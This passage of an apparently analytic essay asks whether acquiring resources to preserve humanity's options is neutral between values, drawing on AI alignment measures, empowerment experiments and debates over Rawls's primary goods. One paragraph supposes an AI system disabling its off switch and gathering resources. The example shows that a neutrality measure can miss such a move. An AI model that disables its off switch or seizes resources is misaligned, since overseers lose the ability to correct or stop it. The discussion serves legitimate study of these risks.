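|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
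| Even help | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | Passes | Passes |
| Lopsided help | 0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.21 | Passes | Fails |
| One loser | 0.6, 0.2, 0.1, −0.3 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.32 | Fails | Fails |

Anyone who looked only at the mean gain would choose lopsided help. The spread is also insufficient on its own, because it doesn't measure whether values are helped or set back. Subtracting 0.2 from each gain in the lopsided case gives 0.4, 0, −0.1 and −0.1. The spread is still 0.21, but two values are now set back. A policy that set every value back by 0.2 would have a spread of zero.

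The result of the unchanged-shares test can depend on the values' starting prospects. Suppose influence is proportional to prospects. If all four values start with equal prospects, the case of even help passes and the other two fail. But if they start at 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, help that is even cuts the leader's share from 42 per cent to 35. If they start at 0.3, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05, the lopsided help triples all four and leaves their shares unchanged. The case with one loser fails from any starting point, because one value's prospects fall while the others' rise.

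Hubinger asks for a procedure that doesn't change how resources or utility are distributed among objectives when all of them have access to it. This is close to the unchanged-shares test, but his formula applies the equal-gain test. He meant it as a starting point for others to work on, according to a commenter who had discussed it with him.

### Who holds the resources

Hubinger's formula applies the procedure to each objective in turn, which suits software because it can be copied for everyone. But the carpenter and the boat-builder can't both use the same timber, even if it is equally useful to them and the spread is therefore zero. To judge an acquisition, one has to keep the holder fixed and work out how well everyone's values are served.

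Wei Dai drew the same distinction in the comments on the post, pointing out that Hubinger had conflated two questions. One is whether copies of a single AI system, each working for different values, would serve some of those values better than others. The other is whether the agents that actually exist can keep their shares of influence by copying one another's strategies, as the strategy-stealing assumption holds. Hubinger agreed that the questions are distinct, but expected them to have the same answer if most early advanced AI systems turned out to be alike.

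Hubinger suggested that an act has impact, in an objective sense, to the extent that it changes which values control which resources. A commenter replied that avoiding deactivation is good for almost all goals, so the spread of its benefits may be small. Suppose an AI system disables its off switch, and this adds 0.2 to its prospects under each of the four goals it might have. The help is even, so the spread is zero, yet the people who wanted to switch the system off have lost control of it. Attainable Utility Preservation would penalise the same act as a change of 0.2. An undecided agent that seizes resources could also have a spread of zero, because the resources could help each of its possible goals equally.

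Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, measured how helping one person affects others. They trained a simulated assistant to help one user in a five-by-five grid of walls and movable boxes, while a bystander pursued separate goals. One version of the assistant had no information about the user's goal. It aimed to preserve the user's options by maximising their "empowerment", roughly how much the user's own actions determine the state of the grid a few steps later.

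Compared with an assistant acting at random, it reduced the bystander's empowerment in 27 to 56 per cent of layouts, depending on what the assistant could do. In one layout, a box trapped the bystander in a corner, and the assistant left it there because freeing the bystander did nothing for the user. A version that inferred the user's goal and served it reduced the bystander's empowerment more often, in 49 to 96 per cent of layouts, though the difference was statistically clear only when the assistant could move any box from anywhere. Keeping options open may well harm other people less than pursuing a definite goal, but it was still far from harmless in these tests, which used very simple worlds.

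### Values that are easier to serve

A single holder can have a milder version of the same problem if the available tools serve some of the holder's values better than others. In *Operationalizing compatibility with strategy-stealing* (2020), Hubinger imagined an AI system that faithfully tries to do whatever Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asks. Pichai wants Google to make money, but also wants his family to be safe and the world to be in a good state. If the system is much better at making money, Pichai might give it a great deal of flexible influence to do that, and his values that are harder to measure could lose out in the long run.

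A reader of the 2019 post asked why people couldn't tell such a system to hold back on the aims it understands until it has worked out the others. Holding back is more or less what option preservation recommends. It would work for somebody who is free to wait, but in Hubinger's example, Google may have to use the system anyway because its competitors are using similar ones.

Some evidence suggests that language models serve values unevenly, though only in what they write. Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026), in *VALUEFLOW*, prompted ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet, to express 32 values at different strengths. For each value, they subtracted the score of the model's ordinary answer from that of its steered answer. This difference has the same form as the gain in Hubinger's formula. Conformity scores hardly changed in either direction. Prompting raised the scores for hedonism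 and most of the rights, but it was hard to lower them. Security was already so prominent in ordinary answers that there was little room to raise it.

Other results are more encouraging. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025), models argued both sides of a debate about equally well, with an average gap of 1.13 points between the winning and losing sides, although the judges gave high marks to most answers. *CLASH* (2025) found that some models are easier to steer towards one value in a pair than towards the other, and that this imbalance is more common in smaller models. Perhaps some of the unevenness comes from limited ability and will shrink as models improve. But writing a persuasive defence of a value is much easier than realising it, and none of these experiments had models try to realise one.

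Calculating a standard deviation from the 32 gains would also be a mistake. Kim and colleagues calibrated the scores separately for each value, and warn that the scores don't form a single scale for comparing different values.

### Choosing the goals and the scales

Hubinger's measure has the same difficulty, and a footnote deals with it by assuming that the units are comparable. The result for the expanders and archivists depends on that assumption. When each party received 30 units of resources, the expanders moved 30 points closer to their ideal and the archivists 60, so the spread was 15 points. If the gains are measured in units of resources, the spread is zero. Neither scale is neutral between the two parties. Measuring progress towards each ideal favours whichever party has the larger ambitions, because it needs more resources to make equal progress, and measuring resources leaves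 out how much further the archivists can get with each unit.

If every value gains something, some choice of scales will always make the gains equal, since one can measure each value's progress in multiples of what it has just gained. But no rescaling turns a loss into a gain, so only the equal-gain test depends on how the scales are matched. This is an advantage for a defender of the usefulness reply who is content with the weaker, all-gain test. The equal-gain test can still be informative, because one can ask how mismatched the scales would have to be for the gains to be equal. In the lopsided case the largest gain is six times the smallest, so anyone who thinks the help was equal has to argue that a point on the first scale is worth only a sixth of a point on the last.

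The spread also depends on which goals are in the set. A commenter on the 2019 post noted that effort can increase the number of paperclips but not the number of perpetual motion machines. Adding the perpetual motion goal to the case of even help raises the spread from zero to 0.08, although the other four values gain as much as before. In a large set, the spread can stay small even when one value loses. If 999 values gain 0.2 and one loses 0.3, the spread is only about 0.016.

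In a 2020 post, Hubinger tried to put easy and difficult goals on an equal footing. For each goal, his measure ranks all possible policies by how well they serve it. If a system does as well as a random pick from the best fraction q of them, its optimisation power for that goal is −log₂ q. Matching a random pick from the best eighth counts as three bits, because three halvings leave an eighth. A procedure is neutral if the number of bits varies little from goal to goal.

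Policies that rank equally for two goals can fulfil them very unequally. Suppose that half of all policies nearly fulfil one goal, and only one in a million does anything for another. A policy picked at random from the best eighth for the first goal will nearly fulfil it, while one picked from the best eighth for the second will almost certainly do nothing for it, yet both score three bits. The ranking also requires a weight for each policy. Hubinger favoured giving simple policies more weight, and a commenter objected that a policy trillions of pages long would count as simple if somebody in a simple universe had written it down in a prominent place. A further condition has to exclude goals that no policy affects, such as building perpetual motion machines.

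Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, started from axioms instead. One says that adding an unreachable goal makes no difference to a person's power, which disposes of the perpetual motion machines. Another, which they call neutrality, says that power depends only on how attainable the various goals are, and not on which goals they are. With some further axioms, these lead to

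power of a person = log₂ Σ C^ζ

where C is the probability that the person would attain a given goal, reduced for delay, and the sum runs over all the goals the person might have. They suggest setting ζ to 2, and require it to be more than 1 because they think that a choice between two certain outcomes gives more power than a choice between two coin tosses.

This formula applies to all goals in the same way, but helping them equally does not give a higher result. Suppose the four values in the table are goals one person might adopt, and each starts at 0.3. The sum of the squared new prospects is 1.00 for even help, 1.38 for lopsided help and 1.22 for the case with one loser. So the person has more power in the last case than with even help, although one goal has become unattainable.

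Between people, Heitzig and Potham's approach is the reverse. Moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one counts as an improvement, and some losses to one person are too severe to be offset by any gain to an equally powerful person. So it matters a great deal whether we think of humanity as a single chooser or as many people who already have values.

No choice of goals and scales looks neutral. If every conceivable goal counts equally, the answer depends on how finely the goals are divided. Counting values by how many people hold them gives little weight to minority values and none to values that people have yet to discover. Heitzig and Potham warn that a convenient choice of goals could lead to wishful thinking.

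Testing only for losses avoids the problem of scales, but still requires a list of goals. The corresponding condition for AI systems is non-obstruction, which Carey and Everitt (2023) analysed in *Human Control*. A system meets this condition if switching it on leaves people at least as able to achieve every goal on the list. Every system fails if the list includes the goal that nobody ever switches on an AI system.

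Choosing how much weight to give each person is no easier. Yang and colleagues trained an assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment, counting the two equally. The bystander gained in 52 per cent of the layouts where the original assistant had done harm, but the user earned less reward. The researchers acknowledge that there is no ground truth about whom to prioritise.

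## The same dispute over Rawls's primary goods

Political philosophers have long argued over whether John Rawls's list of primary goods can be neutral between people who want different lives. MacAskill took the idea of societal primary goods from this list. Rawls first defended it much as the usefulness reply defends resources, by arguing that the goods on it help people whatever their aims. He later replaced that defence.

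### Choosing principles without knowing one's aims

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls asked which principles of justice should govern a society's main institutions. One answer is the principles its members would agree on, but real agreements depend on bargaining strength. A landlord with savings can hold out for better terms than a tenant with none, but this advantage doesn't make the terms fair.

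Rawls therefore imagined an agreement in an "original position", where people choose principles from behind a "veil of ignorance". They know general facts about economics, politics and psychology, but not their own class, talents, temperament or conception of the good (their view of what makes a life worth living). This prevents them from tilting the principles in their own favour. Kis (2002) explains in *Behind the Veil of Ignorance* that the veil also rules out bargaining. The parties, as Rawls calls the people choosing, all have the same information and the same interests, so one of them picked at random could choose for everybody.

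It is less obvious why the veil should hide people's aims. Nobody earns their inborn talents, but Rawls holds people responsible for the lives they choose to lead. Kis suggests that the unearned advantage is having many others who share one's aims. People don't control how many others share their religion, for example, and a majority that knew it was one could insist on principles that suited it.

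But people who don't know what they want can't tell which principles would serve them best. Rawls answers that the parties still know that more primary goods would help them achieve their aims, whatever those are. They are like the school-leaver who saves before choosing a career. Some primary goods are natural, such as health, vigour, intelligence and imagination. The social ones are income, wealth, powers, opportunities, liberties and other rights, and the "social bases of self-respect", meaning whatever in a society supports people's sense of their own worth. Rawls wrote that "whatever one's system of ends, primary goods are necessary means", and that it is rational to want more of them.

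They can now rank principles by the primary goods that each would bring them. Rawls argued that they would choose equal basic liberties, fair equality of opportunity, and the "difference principle", which allows inequalities in wealth and authority only if these benefit the worst-off. Liberties come first, so a gain in income can't justify reducing them.

Rawls also stipulated that the parties feel no envy and don't try to outdo one another. They want "as high an absolute score as possible", whatever anyone else scores, so the unchanged-shares test doesn't matter to them. Ignoring other people's shares is reasonable if equal liberties protect each person's way of life from everyone else's, but it would be rash for people with different values who may later compete for control of the same future.

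### The farmer and the socialist

In his review *Rawls on Justice* (1973), the philosopher Thomas Nagel argued that the idea of primary goods biases the parties' choice towards individualism. As Adrian Piper summarises the objection in *Rawls's Instrumentalism*, the choice of goods works against conceptions of the good that depend on how people in a society are related to one another, so the parties may commit themselves to arrangements that violate their deepest convictions.

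Imagine a novelist who works alone and a farmer who wants to live where neighbours help with one another's harvests. If everybody's income doubles, the novelist can buy more time to write. But the farmer's neighbours can hire machines, and then they no longer need each other's help. The farmer now has less chance of living the life they want, despite having twice the income. They can't buy that life, because it depends on what the neighbours do with their own money.

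Adina Schwartz raised a related objection in *Moral Neutrality and Primary Goods* (1973). On Piper's account, Schwartz argued that parties who prefer more primary goods to fewer would help create a society based on a preference for more wealth. Someone who then discovered that she was a socialist could find such a society unacceptable. Rawls had granted that some people might turn out not to want more, and answered that nobody forces them to take it. But a socialist who gave her own wealth away would still live in a society organised around acquiring wealth.

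Piper points out that these objections treat the parties as real people, who will live in the society they have chosen and may regret the choice. A defender of Rawls can deny that the parties are real people. Rawls called them "theoretically defined individuals", and on that reading nobody leaves the veil of ignorance and discovers that she is a socialist. An advocate of option preservation can't give this answer, because the society that gathers the resources is the same one that later decides how to use them. Its members could discover that they would rather have lived in a different kind of society.

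### What has to be true of everyone's aims

Rawls claimed to assume nothing about people's aims except that they form rational long-term plans, but Kis argues that he assumed much more. The parties try to get as many primary goods as possible and have no other basis for choosing. This is always rational only if nobody in ordinary life has an aim that conflicts with having more primary goods and matters more to them. If some people do have such aims, the parties can't tell whether they are among them, and so can't tell whether more primary goods would benefit them.

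Kis's requirement is so strict that a single exception breaks it. Defenders of the usefulness reply claim only that resources help *almost* any goal, and they can appeal to probabilities. Suppose that in a richer society, 95 out of every 100 people would each gain 10 points and the other five would each lose 40. Somebody with an equal chance of being any of the hundred would gain 7.5 points on average, and might reasonably choose the richer society.

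Rawls can't reason like this, because he tells the parties to ignore probabilities and pick the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule he calls maximin. If they were as cautious about their aims as about their incomes, they would reject the richer society. So the exceptions are a more serious problem for Rawls than for an advocate of option preservation who is content with averages. The policy still fails the all-gain test because the five don't gain.

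Kis also asks whether people with different aims would want the same mix of primary goods. Rawls tried to limit this problem. He put liberties and opportunities first, so they don't have to be weighed against wealth, and his difference principle requires weights only for the goods of the worst-off group. For these weights he relied on intuition about what a member of that group would prefer. Kis replies that finding out who is worst off requires comparing people's goods. Rawls's discussion of weights also leaves out self-respect, which he called perhaps the most important primary good.

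MacAskill's list of societal primary goods raises the same question. A society can sometimes get new technology sooner by accepting a higher risk of catastrophe. Someone who cares most about curing people who are ill now would accept more of that risk than the archivists, who want a record that lasts. Both have a use for technology and safety, but they would still disagree about how much of one to give up for the other.

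Kis's main example is a choice between two social orders that both respect basic rights. The individualist order has private property, markets where strangers can trade, and associations that people join and leave as they like. In the communal order, several people have claims on the same land or goods, kin and neighbours have open-ended obligations to each other, and people belong for life to the groups they are born into.

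The individualist order seems sure to win if we judge by Rawls's list. Incomes are likely to grow faster in a market economy, and Rawls thought that self-respect comes from equal rights and from voluntary associations whose members value what one does. A communalist would answer that people ought to base their self-respect on belonging and tradition. A survey of how people feel couldn't settle this, because the disagreement is about what self-respect should rest on. Kis thinks that the communalists are mistaken, but he objects that anyone who judges by Rawls's list has already assumed so.

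### Four attempts to rescue neutrality

In a 1975 discussion of Rawls, the philosopher Allen Buchanan made an argument that closely resembles the case for option preservation. Buchanan observed that a conception of the good can be mistaken, just as a scientific theory can. A rational person should therefore want freedom of speech and whatever else helps them discover mistakes, along with wealth and other flexible assets that let them act on whatever view they hold next.

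Kis replies with two examples of people who could accept that they might be wrong and still reject Buchanan's advice. A traditional conservative, who believes that too much public debate destroys the traditions that make life good, could want freedom of thought for a discreet and educated few and censorship for everyone else. An ascetic believes that in a world so full of misery, the only life worth living is to work hard and give away everything beyond bare subsistence. Buchanan's argument implies that the ascetic should save something in case of a later conversion to hedonism, but asceticism requires giving those savings away.

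Kis adds, correctly, that nobody can be convinced of a belief and also give the opposite belief an equal chance of being true. But Buchanan's argument requires only that the opposite belief have some chance of being true. Suppose the ascetic will learn the truth in ten years. If the ascetic is right, a coin given away today does 1 unit of good, while a coin given away in ten years does only 0.7, because some of the people it would have helped have died. If hedonism is right, a coin given away does no good and a coin saved for pleasure does 1 unit. An ascetic who is 90 per cent sure expects 0.9 from giving and 0.73 from saving, and should give. One who is 70 per cent sure expects 0.7 from giving and 0.79 from saving, and should save. Saving is better for any ascetic who is less than about 77 per cent sure.

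Saving can therefore be rational, and Kis goes too far if he means that only someone who has abandoned asceticism would do it. But saving suits people who are unsure of their aims and disadvantages people who are confident of them, so a general policy of keeping options open favors the unsure. They may well be right to be unsure, given how often confident people have been wrong about how to live, but that is a reason for doubt and doesn't show that the policy is neutral.

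Some people also expect their judgment to get worse. Kis cites Derek Parfit's example of a young Russian nobleman who will inherit large estates and intends to give the land to the peasants. He expects to have grown conservative by then, so he signs a document giving the land away, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He closes an option because he distrusts his future self to choose well.

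Will Kymlicka, another political philosopher, defended the list by appealing to people's free choices. A communal way of life takes a lot of resources if few people want to share it, but Kymlicka saw no bias in that, because the rest have freely judged other ways of life to be better. Kis strengthens this argument before rejecting it. In his version, if people's free choices would make any society individualist, however it began, communalists would have no complaint about starting with an individualist one.

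Kis answers that people could bring about this change without choosing it. He imagines a village where households support each other with gifts and describes two ways the custom could die out.

- **Growth.** Households use some of their leisure to earn money and go on giving as before. Some are better off and nobody is worse off. But the population grows as incomes rise, and the gifts can't support the larger number of people. The villagers come to depend on the market for survival.
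- **Free-riding.** Households with a surplus sell part of it, each expecting the others to go on giving. So many do this that households in difficulty have to borrow, and they then have nothing to give in later years.

These invented cases show that many free choices can lead to an outcome nobody chose, though they don't show how often communal life has ended this way. In the first case, an observer who applied the all-gain test while the money was coming in and the gifts continued would have found nothing wrong. Kis adds that refusing to join a commune inside a market society isn't the same as rejecting a communal society, where living communally might be much less burdensome.

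A third defence draws on Rawls's concern for the worst-off and on the philosopher Thomas Scanlon's test of whether anyone could reasonably reject a principle. One could compare poor communalists in the individualist order with poor individualists in the communal order, and choose the order that burdens its misfits less. But to weigh these burdens, one first has to decide whether self-respect ought to rest on belonging or on free association. If it ought to rest on belonging, for example, the individualists' complaint is a mistake. Hubinger's measure of neutrality had a similar problem, because it required a common scale for different goals.

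The last defence replaces Rawls's list of primary goods with a single perfect resource. Bruce Ackerman, a legal theorist, imagined "manna", which is infinitely divisible and can become any physical object a person wants. Matter and energy in the hands of a very advanced civilisation would come close to this. Kis grants that manna is neutral by definition, but objects that real people hold particular goods and can't freely turn them into others. He also points out that if manna were the only primary good, liberties would lose their priority, and the parties would have to give up freedom of speech whenever doing so brought them more manna.

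Kis could have conceded less, because manna can become any physical object but can't provide everything people want. It can't give the farmer neighbours who need each other, or produce a forest that nobody has ever cut down for people who want to inherit one.

### What Rawls said in reply

In *Fairness to Goodness* (1975), Rawls answered that the original position is fair to persons, and that he had never promised fairness to every conception of the good they might hold. In *Social Unity and Primary Goods*, his chapter in Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and Beyond* (1982), he gave a fuller account and admitted that *A Theory of Justice* had left it unclear whether the list of primary goods depends only on facts about society or also on a view of what a person is. He now said that it depends on a view of the person, in which citizens are free and equal and their two highest interests are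 in exercising a sense of justice and in being able to form, revise and pursue a conception of the good. Each item on the list serves those interests.

| Primary good | Why free and equal citizens need it |
|---|---|
| Basic liberties, such as freedom of thought and conscience | To develop and use a sense of justice and the ability to choose their aims |
| Freedom of movement and choice of occupation | To pursue their aims, and to act on a decision to change them |
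| Powers and positions of responsibility | To exercise their capacities for self-government |
| Income and wealth | To achieve a wide range of aims, whatever these happen to be |
| Social bases of self-respect | To have a sense of their own worth and pursue their aims with confidence |

The fourth row is the only one in which Rawls still appeals directly to usefulness for many different aims. He also said explicitly that nobody could draw up the list by surveying people's usual aims and asking what means those aims require. He thought people might have few aims in common, and that those few might be of no use to a theory of justice. The usefulness reply relies on this kind of survey, which could still show that resources are useful. But by 1982 Rawls did not think it could show that a list of goods was a fair basis for judging people's claims.

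This new basis also allowed Rawls to accept that a fair share would leave some people dissatisfied. In one of his examples, the same income satisfies a person who is content with milk, bread and beans much more than one who is distraught without expensive wines and exotic dishes. Rawls replied that people have some part in forming their tastes, and that it isn't unfair to expect them to manage on a fair share. In the earlier example of expanders and archivists, this amounts to counting units of resources instead of progress towards each ideal. Rawls's reason for choosing that scale came from his view of citizens as responsible for their aims.

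Rawls set aside people with special medical needs, and thought that the economist Amartya Sen's proposal to look at what people are actually able to do might help with their case. Lehning (1990), in *Liberalism and Capabilities*, goes further, arguing that Sen's proposal gives a better account than Rawls's of the conditions under which all citizens can choose between ways of life.

In *The Priority of Right and Ideas of the Good*, Rawls (1988) answered the charge that his theory is arbitrarily biased towards individualism, and distinguished two senses of neutrality. Institutions have neutrality of aim if they are meant to give all citizens an equal opportunity to pursue any permissible conception of the good, and not to promote one over others. They would have neutrality of effect only if they made no conception more likely than another to gain followers. Rawls accepted neutrality of aim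 but gave up neutrality of effect as impracticable, because a society's basic institutions are bound to influence which ways of life last.

### Whether option preservation can use the same replies

An advocate of option preservation could follow Rawls and start from the ideal that humanity's highest interest is in being able to form and revise its aims. Resources would then matter because they serve that interest. This position is attractive, but it relies on that ideal instead of the usefulness of resources for almost any goal. It would also change the priorities, because Rawls put liberties first and would not trade them for wealth. His argument therefore supports the conditions for reflection much more strongly than it supports a larger stock of matter and energy.

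It also matters who has to accept the ideal. Rawls came to address his theory to citizens of constitutional democracies. According to Kis, the theory then depends on three factual claims: that democratic institutions express certain ideas of justice, that most citizens living under them come to share those ideas, and that conflicting religious or moral views gradually give way. Kis doubts that political convictions always outlast religious ones. He also objects that such a theory can't judge between constitutional democracy and its rivals.

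The difficulty is greater for option preservation, because states and movements that don't share democratic ideals will hold part of the world's resources, and any lasting plan for humanity has to take them into account. Waiting for the conflicting views to give way wouldn't help either. Rawls could welcome that process because it leaves a stable society whose members still disagree about a great deal. But someone who thinks the best values may be ones few people now hold has more reason to worry about institutions that wear down dissenting views.

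Rawls's word "permissible" points to another problem for the usefulness reply. His principles of justice rule out some aims in advance, and he said that it is neither possible nor desirable to help everybody advance their aims, since some people want to oppress others. The usefulness reply doesn't exclude any aims, so it implies that resources being very useful to a tyrant is further evidence that they are neutral. Most advocates of option preservation would surely want to keep tyrants from getting more resources. To justify that, they need a prior view about which aims deserve help, and they can't get one from the usefulness of resources.

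An undecided humanity can easily achieve neutrality of aim, because it has no aim to favour. But giving up neutrality of effect is harder for humanity than for a state. A state that gives it up can still keep the peace and enforce contracts, while humanity would lose part of the choice it meant to make later.

### Options for people whose aims nobody can predict

In *Preserving value in the face of climate change*, Westeren (2025) offers a more modest way to provide for people whose values nobody can foresee. Westeren argues that people today can work out what kinds of options future people will need to be autonomous, without predicting their conceptions of the good. This seems broadly right. A person with only one occupation, one religion and one kind of landscape available has little control over their life, whatever they would have chosen if they had more options.

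The argument assumes that autonomy is valuable, and Westeren defends that assumption openly. The thesis starts from beliefs about value that many people already hold, because climate policy is too urgent to delay until philosophers have changed everybody's mind. That is a sensible basis for policy, but it depends on widespread agreement that autonomy is valuable. Kis's conservative, who would censor debate to protect a tradition, doesn't agree.

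Westeren's options are also quite unlike a stock of resources. The thesis gives priority to preserving things with irreplaceable value, and discusses species, unique landscapes, ways of life and significant places. It opens with the poplars near Oxford whose felling the poet Gerard Manley Hopkins mourned. People have since replanted them twice, and Westeren asks whether something was still lost. Resources can pay for new poplars, but they are much less able to bring back a practice such as Sami reindeer herding in Lapland after the last people who knew it have died.

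So a society could become richer and more capable while the options Westeren has in mind disappear. Well-meant policies can have this effect too, as when the move away from fossil fuels breaks up mining communities. Westeren also asks whether it would matter if future people were content with much less untouched nature only because earlier generations had forced them to get used to it. If it does matter, their contentment wouldn't prove that earlier generations had kept the right options open.

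### Dividing goods and enlarging a total

Rawls used primary goods to decide how to divide things among people, whereas those who argue for preserving options use them to justify increasing a total that somebody holds. Suppose four people have 10 units each. Under one plan, each ends up with 16, for a total of 64. Under another, one person ends up with 70 and the rest still have 10, for a total of 100. The difference principle favours the first plan, because the worst-off have 16 instead of 10. Somebody who wants the largest stock of resources for a later decision would favour the second.

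Rawls's 1982 essay restricts primary goods to questions of justice about a society's basic institutions and says they may be unsuitable for other comparisons. This restriction also affects how much harm a biased list of these goods can do. Within those institutions, a communalist who benefits little from wealth still has equal liberties, which limit what richer people can do to them. If humanity's resources grow in the hands of one government or company, the communalist may have no such protection.

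The comparison favours option preservation in one way. Rawls's parties have to agree on principles for all time, and they must base their choice almost entirely on primary goods. An advocate of option preservation can treat resources as one consideration among several, and revise the policy if it turns out to harm values that people come to care about. A moderate bias that would be unacceptable in a permanent agreement might therefore be tolerable in a provisional policy, provided the people who hold the resources are still willing to revise it.

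Another difference counts against option preservation. The people whom Rawls's parties represent already have conceptions of the good, which the veil hides from the parties, and the parties' decisions about primary goods cannot change those conceptions. A society that has not yet settled its aims will form them while it gathers resources, and that process may influence what it ends up wanting.

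## Values harmed by the act of acquiring

Acquiring a resource can harm a value before anyone has decided what the resource is for. Someone who values a forest that has never been logged loses something when the first trees are cut, even if the timber is stored until humanity has finished reflecting. Goals like this concern how things come about, so theorems about outcomes alone don't cover them. The seriousness of the loss depends partly on whether anyone can restore what was lost, and on whether the harm comes from using the resource or simply from taking control of it.

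### Untouched nature

Mining companies often promise to put a landscape back as they found it. In *Faking Nature*, the philosopher Robert Elliot (1982) called the assumption behind such promises the "restoration thesis", the claim that creating something of equal value later makes up for destroying something valuable now. He argued that this is false of nature because part of a natural area's value lies in its origins, and he compared a restored landscape to a forged painting. As Derek Turner explains in *History and Value*, Elliot's view implies that a restored landscape would be worth less than the original even if nobody could tell them apart.

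If Elliot is right, resources can't buy this. A civilisation with a million times our wealth could copy the forest perfectly, but it could not bring back the original. Katz (1992) goes further in *The Call of the Wild*, holding that nature has value to the extent that it avoids modification by human technology. Hettinger reports in *Nature Restoration as a Paradigm for the Human Relationship with Nature* that Katz regards a restored landscape as an artefact that people make for their own satisfaction.

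Other philosophers defend restoration. Light (1998), in *Restoration of Art and Restoration of Nature*, rejects the comparison with forgery and separates malicious restoration, used as an excuse for doing damage, from restoration that repairs damage already done. King (2019), in *On the Ethical Significance of Ecological Restoration*, sees restoration as collaboration with the rest of nature, not domination. These are good reasons to replant a forest that has already gone, but not to fell one. A policy of gathering resources now and restoring nature later, if reflection favours it, would have to rely on a promise of restoration. Elliot remarked that such promises are notoriously ineffective at putting the damage right, and that people often make them to undermine conservationists' arguments.

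In *The Preservation of Natural Value in the Solar System*, Rolston (1986) extended the concern for nature to lifeless worlds. Rolston thought that natural processes create value wherever they form something distinctive, and proposed rules for recognising it. One is to respect any place that seems to deserve a proper name for what it is in itself. Others are to protect extremes that don't occur on Earth, such as ice volcanoes, and places that hold a record of the past, such as Jupiter's moon Callisto, whose frozen surface preserves the marks of a bombardment four billion years ago.

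Rolston allowed for some uses of space. He suggested that engineers might simulate a nuclear meltdown on one of the Moon's lava plains, though not in the great crater Tycho. So he would accept a good deal of resource gathering if it avoided the places that matter most. But nobody yet knows which places those are. Rolston said that choosing them now would be more foolish than Columbus worrying about where to put America's national parks.

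The astronomer Woodruff Sullivan would allow much less. Likavčan (2025), in *Is the Solar System a Wilderness or a Construction Site?*, quotes his rule: "Cause neither physical nor biological harm to any planetary body and its ecosystems." The rule applies whatever the miners intend to do with the metal, and even if they haven't decided. Likavčan argues against treating space as a wilderness, and prefers to think of the solar system as a construction site that includes the Earth and its life. On this view, conservation is one way of building, and space exploration needs flexible procedures more than absolute rules. That may well be a better basis for policy, but a reason to override Sullivan's value doesn't show that mining leaves it unharmed.

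Existing rules protect other worlds for a narrower reason. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires states to avoid harmfully contaminating them, and NASA's standard requires spacecraft landing on Mars to carry fewer than 500,000 bacterial spores at launch. As Likavčan points out, such rules mainly serve the scientific study of life. They preserve the option of finding out whether Mars ever had life of its own, so advocates of option preservation can fully support them. They do little for someone who values a dead asteroid, because the strictest rules apply only to places that might have harboured life.

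### Setting places aside, or holding them in trust

One reply is that people can gather resources in some places and leave others alone. Elvis and Milligan (2019), in *How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?*, propose that while economic growth remains exponential, humanity should use no more than one eighth of the solar system's exploitable materials. Even an eighth of the asteroid belt's iron would be more than a million times the Earth's estimated ore reserves. If use grew by 3.5 per cent a year, people would reach the limit after about 400 years. Use doubles every 20 years at that rate, so without a limit they would use up the other seven eighths in another 60 years.

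The proposal would leave much untouched, but its main purpose is to prevent future generations from running out of resources. Elvis and Milligan deliberately use a minimal definition of wilderness: places that people may visit but don't treat as a resource. They also accept that the limit might lapse once growth is no longer exponential, which would open the protected seven eighths to use. Even a permanent limit would satisfy only some people who value untouched nature. Rolston might be content if the most distinctive places were in the protected part, but Sullivan's rule forbids mining the first eighth as well.

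Trusteeship is a more thorough answer. Humanity, or an AI system acting for it, would take control of resources but leave them unused until humanity had settled its values. A trustee who guards an asteroid and never touches it does not harm the kind of value Elliot describes, but does harm what Katz values, a natural world outside human control, because the asteroid is now under the trustee's control.

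The trustee may help or harm people who want the asteroid left alone, depending on what would otherwise have happened. Suppose there was an 80 per cent chance that somebody else would have mined it, and there is a 30 per cent chance that the trustee eventually will. The chance that it is left alone rises from 20 per cent to 70. If nobody else could have reached the asteroid, that chance falls from 100 per cent to 70. One defence of acquiring resources is that failing to acquire something also closes off options, because a rival may take it. This defence can restore neutrality towards this value on the all-gain test, but only where rivals are a real threat and the trustee is less likely than they are to use what it holds.

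The trustee could remove the remaining 30 per cent by promising never to mine the asteroid, but it would then have settled one question of value in advance. A trust that leaves the ore in the ground also gives up much of what makes early acquisition attractive, because the ore can't then be used to power computers, pay for research or defend anyone.

### Things that already belong to somebody

Trusteeship is a much weaker answer to people who already have a claim on what the trustee takes. They lose control of it as soon as the trustee gains control, even if the trustee leaves it untouched. In *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians* (1980), the US Supreme Court upheld an award of more than $100 million for the Black Hills of South Dakota, which the United States had taken from the Sioux in 1877. Money has about as many uses as any resource can have, but the Sioux have refused it as a substitute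 for the hills, because the hills are sacred to them and they want the land back.

Nothing could restore Elliot's untouched landscape, but returning the hills would restore much of what the Sioux lost. It still wouldn't give back the generations they spent without the land. People make similar claims about space. In December 2023 Buu Nygren, president of the Navajo Nation, asked NASA to delay the launch of a private Moon lander carrying human remains, because many Indigenous cultures hold the Moon sacred.

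Setting land aside for nature can also override these claims. Elvis and Milligan distance their idea of wilderness from the idea that wilderness is what remains after someone has cleared indigenous peoples from the land. Creating a nature reserve in that way protects one neglected value while violating another.

Some moral limits on taking apply even where nobody has a prior claim. John Locke argued in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that people may take from the common stock what they have worked on if they leave "enough, and as good" for others. The limit is the same whether the taker wants the land for a hospital or a casino, so it also applies to a taker with no plans for the land. The first few mining companies in the asteroid belt would easily meet Locke's condition, but a government that took most of the solar system would not. The Outer Space Treaty likewise forbids states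 to appropriate the Moon or any other celestial body, even if they have not decided what to do with it.

Locke's theory is particularly awkward for trustees because he also thought that nobody should take more than they can use before it spoils. If someone fenced land and let its produce rot, he thought anyone else could take the land. Lovers of wilderness can accept a trust because it leaves resources idle, but on Locke's view leaving them idle undermines the trustee's right to hold them.

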